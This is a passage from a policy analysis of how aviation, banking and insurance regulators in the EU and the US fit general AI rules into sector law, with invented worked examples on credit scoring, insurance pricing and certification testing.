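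The second notice is meant to connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to ground handling. In September 2026, EASA was still working towards requirements for particular domains, according to Ryan's (2026) report from its Cologne conference, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The specifications remain a proposal, and the part that would tie them to pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers is less advanced.

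### Levels of authority

The AI Act distinguishes high-risk systems from others, and EASA also considers how much authority a system has over decisions. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains how EASA subdivides three of them. The examples are invented and all concern a system that helps pilots avoid other aircraft.

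| Level | Relation between AI and human | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information with no link to a decision | Cleans up camera images |
| 1A | AI assists the human | Marks nearby aircraft on a screen |
| 1B | AI helps the human decide | Recommends a turn |
| 2A | AI and human cooperate | Flies a turn that the pilot has assigned to it |
| 2B | AI and human collaborate | Works out a new route with the pilot and flies part of it |
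| 3A | AI decides, and a human can override it | Turns by itself unless the pilot stops it |
| 3B | AI decides, and no human can override it | Turns by itself with no means of intervention |

How much evidence the applicant needs depends on the level and on the harm a failure could cause. A recommendation that the pilot can check against the radar needs less evidence than a turn the aircraft makes by itself.

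Level 3B fits badly with Article 14 of the AI Act, which expects people to be able to intervene. A regulator that had to copy Article 14 would struggle to allow a Level 3B system, but EASA only has to take the article into account, so it could eventually approve one if the evidence showed that human intervention made things worse. The current proposal doesn't go that far. EASA's further concept paper of June 2026 explores Level 3, along with techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

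The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to AI at a much lower level of autonomy. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position rules out EASA's Level 2, in which the system makes automatic decisions under human supervision. Pilots have jobs at stake, but their concern about supervision is sound, because a pilot who watches a system that is almost always right may not be ready when it is wrong. EASA accepts that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and wants evidence on training, alerts and recovery.

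### Assuring software that learns

Engineers traditionally check aircraft software by breaking down what the system must do into smaller requirements and tracing each one to the code that carries it out. They cannot trace requirements in the same way for a trained neural network, because it learns a task such as recognising a glider against cloud from examples and has no line of code for it.

EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which applies the same discipline to the data and the training process. For a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, it would run roughly as follows, with invented details:

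1. **Operational domain.** The company declares the conditions in which the system will work, such as daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres and heights up to 3,000 metres.
2. **Data.** It collects and labels images that represent all these conditions, records where they came from, and keeps the training and test images independent of each other. If it has no images of gliders over snow, it must collect some or exclude snow from the domain.
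3. **Verification.** It tests whether the model works on images it has never seen, and whether small changes, such as glare or a dirty lens, make it fail.
4. **Safety assessment.** It works out what a missed aircraft or a false warning could lead to, and links the test results to that analysis.
5. **Monitoring.** It sets measurable indicators for performance in service and looks for signs that performance is slipping.

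The system is not allowed to learn while in use. The company can retrain it on the ground and release the new version through a controlled, documented change, much as the maker of an American medical device does under a change control plan.

Testing alone can't practically show that an AI system is reliable enough for the most critical aviation functions. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a miss, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, which is feasible. But aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy a large aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. This is probably one reason why EASA says it will initially limit how critical an AI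 system's function can be. For example, a camera that supplements the pilot's own lookout could qualify long before one that replaces it.

EASA's requirements for AI tools used on the ground also depend on whether people check the output. If a maintenance company independently checks every output, the tool may need no approval. If engineers rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs a level of qualification that matches the risk.

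### What comes from the AI Act and what from aviation

EASA presents the proposal as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but its rulemaking plan builds on a concept paper the agency published in March 2024, before the Act took effect that August. The Act and the concept paper contribute roughly as follows.

| Subject | AI Act | Aviation practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Article 9: risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Assurance that rises with the harm a failure could cause |
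| Data | Article 10: representative data, examined for bias | A declared operational domain that the data must cover |
| Human role | Article 14: people can oversee the system and step in | Levels of authority, training and recovery |
| Reliability | Article 15: appropriate accuracy and robustness | Learning assurance, limits on criticality, no learning in use |

On most subjects, the AI Act names the topic and aviation supplies the method, but ethics is the main exception. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, partially maps the agency's ethics objectives to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the AI Act. The provisions it quotes concern risks to fundamental rights and biased data, subjects on which certification engineers had little established practice. The mapping doesn't cover learning assurance or the levels of authority,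 and it doesn't show whether meeting an objective would fully satisfy the matching article.

Some of the ethics objectives, such as those on societal and environmental impact, go beyond the Act's high-risk articles. An EU expert group's 2020 general checklist for trustworthy AI contains similar items, so aviation may have inherited them from a framework older than the Act.

EASA's ethics objectives cover the loss of pilots' skills, because a crew that relies on software may be out of practice when the software fails. The European Cockpit Association wants the data that pilots generate to be protected, with collective consent before anyone uses it and a ban on using it to punish them. Airlines learn about dangers partly because crews report their own mistakes, and pilots may report fewer mistakes if they think their recordings will train a commercial product or end up in a disciplinary file.

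## Credit scoring and insurance in the European Union: the supervisors' mapping

Banks and insurers will have to follow both the AI Act and their own sector's law, as makers of medical devices will. Two of the Act's high-risk uses are in finance: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risks or setting prices in life and health insurance. From 2 December 2027, the Madrid bank's credit model will therefore have to comply with the Act as well as banking law, consumer credit law and the rules on digital resilience.

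The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, has compared the Act with these laws requirement by requirement. Its mapping is probably the most detailed official comparison of a general AI law with one sector's rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) describes the mapping as an annex to a letter of 21 November 2025 from the EBA to two departments of the European Commission.

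The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) found that 92 per cent of EU banks were using AI and the other 8 per cent were testing or discussing it. These figures cover every use, from chatbots to fraud checks, so they don't show how many banks use AI to score borrowers.

### One full match

The EBA graded each match between the AI Act and financial law as fully aligned, partially aligned or complementary. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU's AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025) reports that "fully aligned" meant "substantively identical", and that only one match received that grade. Roughly a third of the mapping's entries have no grade because financial law contains nothing comparable.

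The full match is the right to an explanation. If the Madrid bank refuses someone a consumer loan because of its model, that person can ask why under both the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive, whose revised version applies from 20 November 2026. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, so a mortgage applicant would have to rely on other rules, including the AI Act.

The middle grades are harder for a bank to use. Unlike the subset and superset labels in NIST's method, "partially aligned" doesn't indicate which text is stricter, so a bank still has to read both provisions to find out how much work is left.

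### Where the Act gives financial firms relief

The Act spares financial firms some duplicated work, but only on certain subjects. Its clauses provide a full or partial derogation from four requirements and allow firms to combine five with their sector duties.

| Treatment | Requirements | Effect for the Madrid bank |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial derogation | Quality management, the deployer's monitoring, reporting of serious incidents, the right to an explanation | Following financial law replaces all or part of the AI Act duty |
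| Combination | Risk management, keeping technical documents, the provider's logs, the deployer's logs, monitoring after launch | The duty remains, but the bank can meet it through a process or file it already has |
| No relief for financial firms | Data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, the fundamental rights impact assessment | The bank must meet the AI Act duty in full, even if financial law covers similar ground |

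Some of the derogations have conditions. The one for serious incidents, for example, applies only if financial law has an equivalent reporting duty, and even then the bank must report breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

The EBA drew the Commission's attention to this lack of relief. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* explains that the Act offers no synergies with financial law on human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, although financial law already has extensive requirements in these areas. Many of those requirements are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on financial firms' computer systems, and in the rules on bank capital.

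It is odd that the AI Act now defers to the Cyber Resilience Act on cybersecurity but not to DORA, the main cybersecurity law for banks. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products placed on the market, so it probably won't help a bank that builds a credit model for its own use. Article 15 of the AI Act also covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting false records in the training data, which may justify part of the difference. But lawmakers could have let compliance with DORA count toward some of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

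The lack of relief on data is easier to defend. Bank capital rules set standards for data because bad data can lead a bank to underestimate its losses. Article 10 of the AI Act also requires checking data for biases that could lead to discrimination, which a dataset can contain even if it predicts losses well.

### Two rows of the mapping

Banking law already requires many of the same things as the AI Act's quality management rules, including clear lines of responsibility, internal controls, independent checks and records. Article 17 of the Act lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, and a bank that follows the governance rules in banking law automatically satisfies ten of them. The other three are risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

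The derogation is generous, because one of the ten elements is a set of procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data, and a bank could have excellent general governance without a procedure for labelling data. The loss is small, however, because Article 10 still applies to the data themselves.

The fundamental rights impact assessment has only one counterpart, the Consumer Credit Directive's article on non-discrimination. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a bank to carry out this assessment before it first uses a credit-scoring system. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the authority of the results.

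The directive's article forbids discriminatory conditions for credit, which is a rule about results. It doesn't tell a bank to look for discrimination beforehand.

Suppose 9,000 of the Madrid bank's loan applicants would repay, and 900 of them live in districts with many recent immigrants. The figures are invented.

| Applicants who would repay | Number | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with many recent immigrants | 900 | 630 | 70% |
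| Other districts | 8,100 | 7,290 | 90% |

With equal rates, the model would have approved another 180 people in the first group, or 2 per cent of the bank's good customers. Wrongly rejecting them costs the bank some profit but doesn't threaten its solvency, which is the supervisor's main concern.

The bank's usual checks would probably miss the problem too. Banks test a credit model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did later, but the 270 people it wrongly rejected in these districts never got a loan, so they left no repayment record. The model can therefore look accurate while it keeps making the same mistake. Statisticians can estimate what rejected applicants would have done, but all their methods rely on assumptions.

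An impact assessment would at least require the bank, before launching the model, to consider who might be wrongly rejected. But Article 27 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the bank could note the risk, describe its complaints procedure and launch the model anyway.

A code based only on European banking law would therefore have detailed rules on who approves a model but very few on whom it harms. A crosswalk that counted any match as coverage would hide this difference, because both topics have at least one entry.

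### No significant contradictions, several supervisors

The EBA's main finding was that the AI Act does not significantly contradict EU banking and payments law. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* adds that the EBA sees no immediate need for new guidelines or changes to existing ones. The mapping isn't itself guidance, so a bank can't rely on a grade to prove that it complies.

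The mapping shows no contradictions between the two sets of rules, but in about a third of the entries this is because the rules have nothing in common. It shows that the Madrid bank can obey both sets, though the bank may still have to do a good deal of extra work. The EBA accepts that banks will need to put some effort into integrating them.

In March, the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) explained the overlap by the laws' different purposes, with the AI Act protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and financial law protecting financial stability. This distinction is too simple, since consumer credit law also protects borrowers, but it helps explain why the two rows above look so different.

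Supervisors can also disagree when the laws they enforce don't conflict. Suppose the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, finds that adding postcodes makes a bank's predictions of default more accurate. The authority that enforces the AI Act might find that postcodes stand in for ethnic origin and want them removed. The EBA notes that several authorities will supervise the same bank and will have to cooperate.

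The Act limits the number of authorities by making the national financial supervisor responsible for AI directly connected with financial services. A country may choose another body if it ensures coordination. banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking* reports that Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, already checks firms for banned practices and for transparency. Ireland has given the job to its central bank.

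In 2024 the bigger worry was that the European Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's regulation of model risk, as a policy-maker warned in Clancy's (2024) *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*. The 2026 amendments seem to have reduced that danger. They gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of some AI systems, but CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists financial institutions among the exceptions. National authorities will supervise those institutions instead, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

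A large bank still deals with the ECB, a national financial supervisor and a data protection authority. The EBA plans to promote a common approach among financial supervisors and AI Act authorities in 2026 and 2027.

### Which systems count

The mapping helps only with high-risk systems. The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, explains which systems the draft guidelines treat as high-risk.

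| Purpose of the AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes |
| Setting the price of a loan, and nothing else | No |
| Scoring and pricing in one integrated process | Yes |
| Detecting fraud in loan applications, as its main purpose | No |
| Setting premiums for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Setting those premiums and detecting fraud in one system | Yes |
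| Handling insurance claims, and nothing else | No |

A separate pricing system may use the score from a high-risk system without becoming high-risk itself. This leaves a gap for borrowers, because offering someone a loan at 24 per cent interest when their neighbour pays 7 can shut them out as effectively as a refusal.

The bigger dispute is about the models that banks have used for decades. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, which adds up a few weighted facts about an applicant and turns the total into a probability of default:

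probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose *z* = −3 + 2 × (debts ÷ yearly income) + 1 × (missed payments). For an applicant whose debts are half a year's income and who has never missed a payment, *z* is −2 and the probability of default is about 12 per cent. One missed payment raises *z* to −1 and the probability to about 27 per cent. A reader can see from the formula how the missed payment changed the result, which is seldom possible with a large neural network.

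AFME's *Consultation Response* (2026), from the trade association for Europe's large banks, argues that fixed models of this kind shouldn't count as AI because people choose the variables, the models don't adapt, and their results are easy to explain. If they do count, AFME wants them kept out of the high-risk class, citing an ECB opinion that highly explainable models shouldn't be high-risk merely because of what banks use them for.

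The digital rights organisation CDT Europe argues that regression models can seriously affect people's rights in credit, insurance and welfare, and should remain subject to the high-risk requirements, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

CDT Europe has the better argument on harm. The model in the Madrid bank example could have been a regression with a weight for postcode, and its simplicity would not have helped the people it wrongly rejected. AFME is right that simple models are easier to check, but this also makes the Act's documentation and oversight requirements cheaper to meet. An exemption would give banks an incentive to label their models as traditional statistics, and could remove much of today's credit scoring from the Act.

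Financial law avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the definition of AI. A bank has to manage the risk of a bad model whether or not the model counts as AI.

AFME also wants a clearer boundary for when AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, count as high-risk. It describes an assistant that collects an applicant's documents, looks up the bank's policies and drafts a memo for a human, without scoring anyone or recommending a decision. AFME thinks this assistant should stay outside the high-risk class even though it is part of a credit process. This seems reasonable if the memo sticks to the facts, but a memo that puts three old debts in the first paragraph and a recent pay rise in the last could still steer the decision. The bank would need to test how the memos affect reviewers' decisions.

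### EIOPA's opinion on the rest of insurance

The Act's high-risk list does not include car and home insurance, or claims handling in any line of insurance. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EBA's counterpart for insurance, addressed these uses in August 2025 in its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025). The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. It leaves out high-risk systems to avoid overlap and creates no new requirements.

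An insurer should first assess how much harm a system could do, then choose proportionate measures. The criteria include the number of customers, the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy and the effect on the insurer's finances. Some criteria are specific to insurance, such as whether the law requires the cover.

Suppose an insurer has two AI systems, one that reads garage invoices and one that sets the price of car insurance. A mistake by the first could delay a payment, but a clerk can correct it, so light checks are enough. The second affects every customer, and drivers are legally required to have car insurance, so it needs tests before and after release, detailed records, and explanations customers can understand.

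The opinion groups the measures under six headings, each with a basis in insurance law.

| EIOPA's heading | A basis in insurance law | Closest part of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and ethics | Duty to act honestly and fairly in customers' best interests | The rules on bias in Article 10 |
| Data governance | Complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating reserves | Article 10 |
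| Documentation and record keeping | Orderly records of the business | Articles 11 and 12 |
| Transparency and explainability | Understandable information about the insurance product | Article 13 |
| Human oversight | Effective internal controls | Article 14 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Internal controls and DORA | Article 15 |

The last heading is identical to the title of Article 15 of the AI Act. So the opinion takes much of its structure from the Act but its legal force from insurance law. None of the previous cases inherits in this way. One advantage is that changes to the Act's high-risk requirements wouldn't automatically change what an insurer must do.

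Some of the legal bases are strained. The duty to give customers understandable information is about the policy they are buying, so applying it to explanations of an algorithm takes some interpretation. The basis for fairness is much firmer, because treating customers fairly is already a central duty in selling insurance.

Fairness is also where insurance differs most from other sectors, because insurance depends on charging people according to their risk. EIOPA's illustrative annex warns that some common measures of fairness between groups can conflict with actuarial fairness, the principle of charging the same price for the same risk.

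Suppose an insurer charges safe drivers €400 and risky drivers €900. In group A, 10 per cent of drivers are risky, and in group B 30 per cent are. Every driver pays the right price for their own risk, but the average price is €450 in group A and €550 in group B. The insurer would fail demographic parity, which requires favourable outcomes at equal rates, because 90 per cent of group A get the low price and only 70 per cent of group B do. To equalise the rates, it would have to undercharge some risky drivers or overcharge some safe ones.

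EIOPA leaves the choice of measure to the insurer. That makes sense for an opinion that covers everything from chatbots to pricing, but it lets an insurer pick a measure it already passes. A national supervisor would do well to ask for results on at least two measures.

Insurance law is more specific than Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act about proxies, which are facts that stand in for a characteristic insurers may not use. European insurers may not charge men and women different premiums. EIOPA repeats the Commission's example that insurers may still charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even if men drive more of these cars, but may not base car insurance prices on a driver's height or weight. A supervisor can apply this example directly to an AI model.

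### The costs of the opinion and the insurers' response

EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) explains why the authority acted. In the survey it cites, 50 per cent of non-life insurers already used AI and another 30 per cent expected to within three years. Among life insurers, the figures were 24 and 39 per cent. Non-life insurance includes car and home cover, so much of the present use lies outside the Act's high-risk class.

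EIOPA compared its opinion with doing nothing and with writing detailed guidance for particular uses. It concluded that doing nothing would leave firms unsure of the rules and let national supervisors take different approaches. Detailed guidance would give more protection for the uses it covered, but it would require many staff, be issued piecemeal and cost insurers more. EIOPA expects the opinion to add limited costs because insurers must follow the underlying law anyway.

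The assessment contains no estimate in euros and no evidence from insurers that had tried the measures. Its conclusion about costs is plausible for a firm with good controls, but less so for one that has never tested its pricing model for bias. EIOPA also acknowledges in the assessment that high-level guidance may be too vague for some uses, and has said it will examine particular systems in more detail. In August 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, it will review how national supervisors apply it.

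Insurers were wary during the consultation. Their trade association, Insurance Europe, wanted EIOPA to distinguish internal tools from customer-facing ones, and machine learning from generative AI. It also asked EIOPA to focus on clarifying existing rules. The final opinion does treat customer-facing use as a sign of higher impact, and it keeps to interpreting existing law.

Insurance Europe also warned of dual supervision, because in some countries one authority may check compliance with the AI Act while another enforces insurance law. The final opinion doesn't resolve this. An insurer that sells both life and car cover could be supervised by one authority for its life pricing model and another for its car pricing model, even if the same team built both with the same software.

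The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) welcomed the opinion but asked for a clear distinction between traditional models and AI. This distinction matters less under insurance law than under the Act. EIOPA uses the Act's definition of an AI system, but adds that insurers must manage the risks of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

### The guidelines that banks are waiting for

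In November 2025 the European Parliament called existing financial law largely sufficient for current uses of AI and asked the Commission for clear, practical guidance on how that law fits with the AI Act. The Commission promised guidance on this in its March reply.

The Commission's guidance on how the AI Act interacts with other EU laws is running late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay*, reported that it would come only around the third quarter of 2026. The Commission's consultation text on high-risk systems, reproduced in AAE's (2026) July response, still described further guidance as forthcoming. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned documents, including guidelines on the interplay with other EU law and a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, the requirement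 for which banking law offers the least help.

The postponement of the high-risk requirements has eased some of the pressure on banks. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks welcomed the delay, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. A bank that wants to use the extra time can now see from the EBA's mapping where its existing procedures fall short, but it has no official answer on how much of the remaining work those procedures can replace.

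## American banks: 230 control objectives built on a general framework

European financial supervisors compared the law they already enforce with the AI Act. The United States has no general federal AI law, so the financial industry and the US Treasury built bank controls on a voluntary framework. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework keeps the four functions of NIST's AI RMF (govern, map, measure and manage) and adds 230 control objectives, which are short statements of what a firm should have in place. The Ohio bank with the credit model can choose whether to adopt them.

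The Treasury released the framework and a dictionary of AI terms on 19 February 2026 (Paul Hastings, *Daily Financial Regulation Update*, 2026). These were two of six resources it had planned to publish that month. The other four were out by 26 March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026).

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector* presents the framework as support for the White House's AI Action Plan. In that plan, the White House told NIST to remove diversity language from its own framework, but the bank version still includes fairness among the principles to which it assigns its objectives.

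### Who wrote it

American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes the partnership behind the framework, the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group. The private partner is the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry-run non-profit with more than 70 member organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard. The public partner is a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory bodies, chaired by a Treasury official. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, co-wrote and hosts the documents.

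More than 100 financial entities took part, from credit unions to multinational banks, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG contributed to the framework and now sells help with using it.

So the firms that may adopt the controls had a leading part in writing them. This has an advantage, since people who run bank systems know which controls are workable, and the list is still long, at 230 control objectives. The bigger concern is the thin range of views behind a framework that covers lending decisions. The Treasury, KPMG and American Banker name firms, trade associations and public agencies as participants, but no consumer or civil rights groups, although the Treasury also mentions "other key stakeholders".

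The Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a reply to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, gives some idea of the industry's preferences. The institute argues that firms may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reaches a decision, and that supervisors should rely mainly on governance, testing, monitoring and documentation. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but American law entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, which a good test record doesn't supply.

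### How a bank finds its stage

The framework has four parts. A questionnaire sorts the firm into one of four stages of AI adoption. The main document, a risk and control matrix, lists the 230 objectives and the stages at which each applies. A guidebook explains how to use both, and a reference guide gives examples of controls and evidence for every objective.

FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the number of objectives at each stage, and the descriptions below condense KPMG's.

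| Stage | How the firm uses AI | Objectives that apply | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | For non-critical tasks, without facing customers or handling sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | To drive some outcomes, but not critical decisions, and with no models of its own | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | For autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data or its own models | 230 | 37 |

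The questionnaire covers six subjects: business impact, governance, how the firm deploys AI, its use of other companies' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. According to FTI, a firm starts with the statements for the Embedded stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any of the six statements fits. Its most advanced answer therefore determines the stage for the whole firm.

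The Ohio bank could find this harsh. Suppose the credit model is its only AI system. The bank built the model itself, the model uses borrowers' financial records, and lending is one of a bank's most critical functions. The bank may well count as Embedded, which would put all 230 objectives in scope, as many as for JPMorganChase.

This happens because the questionnaire classifies firms, while the AI Act classifies systems. The Madrid bank will therefore have heavy duties for its credit model and almost none for a program that sorts its post. An American bank has to decide for itself how much effort to put into each objective for each system.

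FTI considers a hypothetical mid-sized bank with a customer chatbot and ChatGPT access for all staff. Whether this bank is Minimal or Evolving depends partly on what employees type into ChatGPT, since one employee who pastes in customer records could expose the bank to more risk than its controls allow for. FTI recommends choosing Evolving, the higher stage, which has 193 objectives instead of 126. Consultancies profit from long lists of controls, but this advice looks right because the chatbot serves customers, which KPMG's description of the Minimal stage excludes.

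FTI also points out that a bank can't complete the questionnaire without knowing where it uses AI, yet making that inventory is one of the tasks in the matrix. The task falls under subcategory Govern 1.6, which has six objectives, from finding unauthorised use by staff to analysing risk across all the bank's systems. A bank will have to draw up a rough list first and improve it later.

### From 72 subcategories to 230 objectives

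The Cyber Risk Institute describes its 230 control objectives as a fourth tier beneath NIST's functions, categories and subcategories. On average there are a little over three objectives for each of the 72 subcategories, but the ratio varies a good deal between functions.

| Function | NIST subcategories | Bank objectives | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
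| Map | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| Manage | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |
| Total | 72 | 230 | 3.2 |

Govern contains 26 per cent of NIST's subcategories but 35 per cent of the bank objectives, while Measure's share falls from 31 per cent to 26. These counts are a crude guide to effort, since one objective on bias testing could take more work than ten on policies. Still, the framework grew most in policies, responsibilities and oversight, where banks already had plenty of experience. A sector body could have set some of the thresholds that NIST's text lacks, but Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, indicates that banks must still define their own for how explainable a model should be.

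### One subcategory, down to the evidence

KPMG traces one branch of the matrix from top to bottom.

1. **Function.** Govern calls for a culture of risk management.
2. **Category.** Govern 1 calls for effective policies and procedures for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks.
3. **Subcategory.** Govern 1.1 calls for the organisation to understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements that involve AI. NIST's own hierarchy stops here.
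4. **Control objective.** Under Govern 1.1.1, the firm identifies and monitors the laws, contracts and sector requirements that apply to it and builds them into its policies, procedures and operations. It also updates its documents and verifies compliance as the requirements change.

Other objectives share the same parent. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Braswell, 2026), a summary for lawyers, lists Govern 1.1.3, which covers audits and impact assessments to check that AI systems comply with the law.

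An objective describes a result, and a control is a specific step a firm takes to achieve it. For each objective, the reference guide gives five illustrative controls and four examples of evidence that they work. Over 230 objectives, that comes to 1,150 controls and 920 examples, which helps explain why the guide is more than 400 pages long.

The Ohio bank might meet Govern 1.1.1 as in this invented example. A compliance officer keeps a register that links each law to the systems it affects, including the rule on giving reasons for a refusal, which is linked to the credit model. Each time the bank retrains the model, she checks whether the reasons in 200 refusal letters match the factors that lowered the scores most. In one check, 12 letters give a short credit history as the reason when missed payments lowered the score most. The bank corrects the program that writes the letters and tests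 again. Its evidence would be the dated register entry, both sets of test results, the record of the correction and the officer's approval.

A lawyer's memo listing the relevant statutes would largely satisfy Govern 1.1 itself, even if nobody had read any of the letters. The practical gain from the fourth tier is that someone has to check them, but this gain is limited because the objective sets no maximum for the number of wrong letters. KPMG cautions that the examples don't guarantee that a firm will meet the expectations of regulators or auditors.

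### What NIST's framework missed

The matrix places every bank objective under a NIST subcategory, so readers can't find what the general framework left out by looking for objectives with no NIST counterpart. Any new concern had to go under the nearest existing heading, so additions show up only as objectives that fit their headings awkwardly.

| Bank objective | NIST parent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
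| An acceptable-use policy for AI (Govern 1.2.3) | Policies reflect the characteristics of trustworthy AI | Loose |
| Managing and retaining data (Govern 1.1.6) | The organisation understands and documents legal requirements | Loose |
| Tracking people's consent and their requests about their data (Measure 2.10.3) | The organisation examines and documents privacy risk | Goes further than the parent |
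| Monitoring performance in use (Measure 2.4.1) | The organisation monitors systems in use | Close |

The control objectives that fit NIST's framework less closely mostly concern daily administration, such as what employees may type into a chatbot or what happens when a customer withdraws consent. NIST published the framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, which probably explains why it has no obvious place for an acceptable-use policy.

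Little of this is about banking. Braswell and FTI together describe 16 objectives by number, and a hospital could use all of them with few changes. These aren't a representative sample, because Braswell chose objectives that concern lawyers and FTI chose ones that suited its chatbot example. The banking content seems to come more from the material behind the objectives. KPMG lists the federal model-risk guidance, Singapore's AI guidelines for financial firms and the EU AI Act among the sources, and Lowenstein links the bias controls to American statutes on equal credit opportunity and credit reporting.

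After the Treasury announced the project but before it released the framework, security specialists told American Banker what they wanted in it, including an inventory of models, human review of autonomous systems and automatic circuit breakers for AI agents. The newspaper later found matching controls in the released framework. But the AI RMF, the general framework, already covered most of this, with provisions for inventories, human oversight and ways to switch systems off.

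The circuit breakers are at best a partial match for an objective on rapid, controlled shutdown. Ram Varadarajan of the security firm Acalvio wanted software that disconnects an agent as soon as its outputs cross a set boundary. A bank could arguably satisfy the objective by giving an employee an off switch, which is slower if the agent is moving money overnight.

The Cyber Risk Institute told the Financial Stability Board that practices adopted firm by firm may not fully address some AI risks. Many banks may depend on the same few models, so that one fault could spread through the whole system, and AI agents from different firms may interact in ways that neither firm sees. The institute asked regulators to treat concentration as a shared concern. The AI RMF is a guide for individual organisations, and a profile built on it has the same limit, so a bank could meet all 230 objectives and still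 run the same model as all its competitors.

### The burden on small banks

The Treasury designed the six resources particularly for small and mid-sized institutions, according to its announcement, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*. The stages are meant to keep the work proportionate, and they probably do for a bank that barely uses AI.

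The second stage takes much more work than the first. Suppose, for illustration, that checking and documenting one objective takes ten hours. An Initial bank would need 210 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. A Minimal bank would need 1,260 hours, an Evolving bank 1,930 and an Embedded bank 2,300, which is more than a full working year. A community bank that starts using an AI tool for routine internal tasks could go from five weeks of work to more than seven months.

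The true figures will be lower for firms that already have some of the controls. FTI expects a bank to have versions of vendor evaluation, performance monitoring and incident response in place, because it needs them for other purposes. It finds the weakest coverage around general tools such as ChatGPT. Even so, FTI calls the work a heavy lift that involves the legal, technology and personnel departments as well as the board. In a bank with 40 employees, one person covers more than one of those departments.

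Small banks also buy most of their AI. David Brumley of the security firm Bugcrowd told American Banker that a significant gap in AI governance is whether small and mid-sized firms can reasonably manage the risks of other companies' systems. The framework has a section on these risks, including checks on how vendors handle data. A bank can use it to decide what to ask, but a small bank has little power to make a large software company answer. The Cyber Risk Institute's proposal that firms keep an "AI bill of materials" would help if vendors adopted it. This is a list of the models, software libraries and data sources behind each system, so that a bank can quickly see which of its tools rely on a faulty component.

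The institute also praised the Financial Stability Board for letting requirements vary with a firm's size and the importance of each use of AI, so that compliance costs don't overwhelm small institutions. The institute's own questionnaire makes less allowance for size, which may influence a firm's answers but isn't one of the six subjects.

### Whether banks will use it

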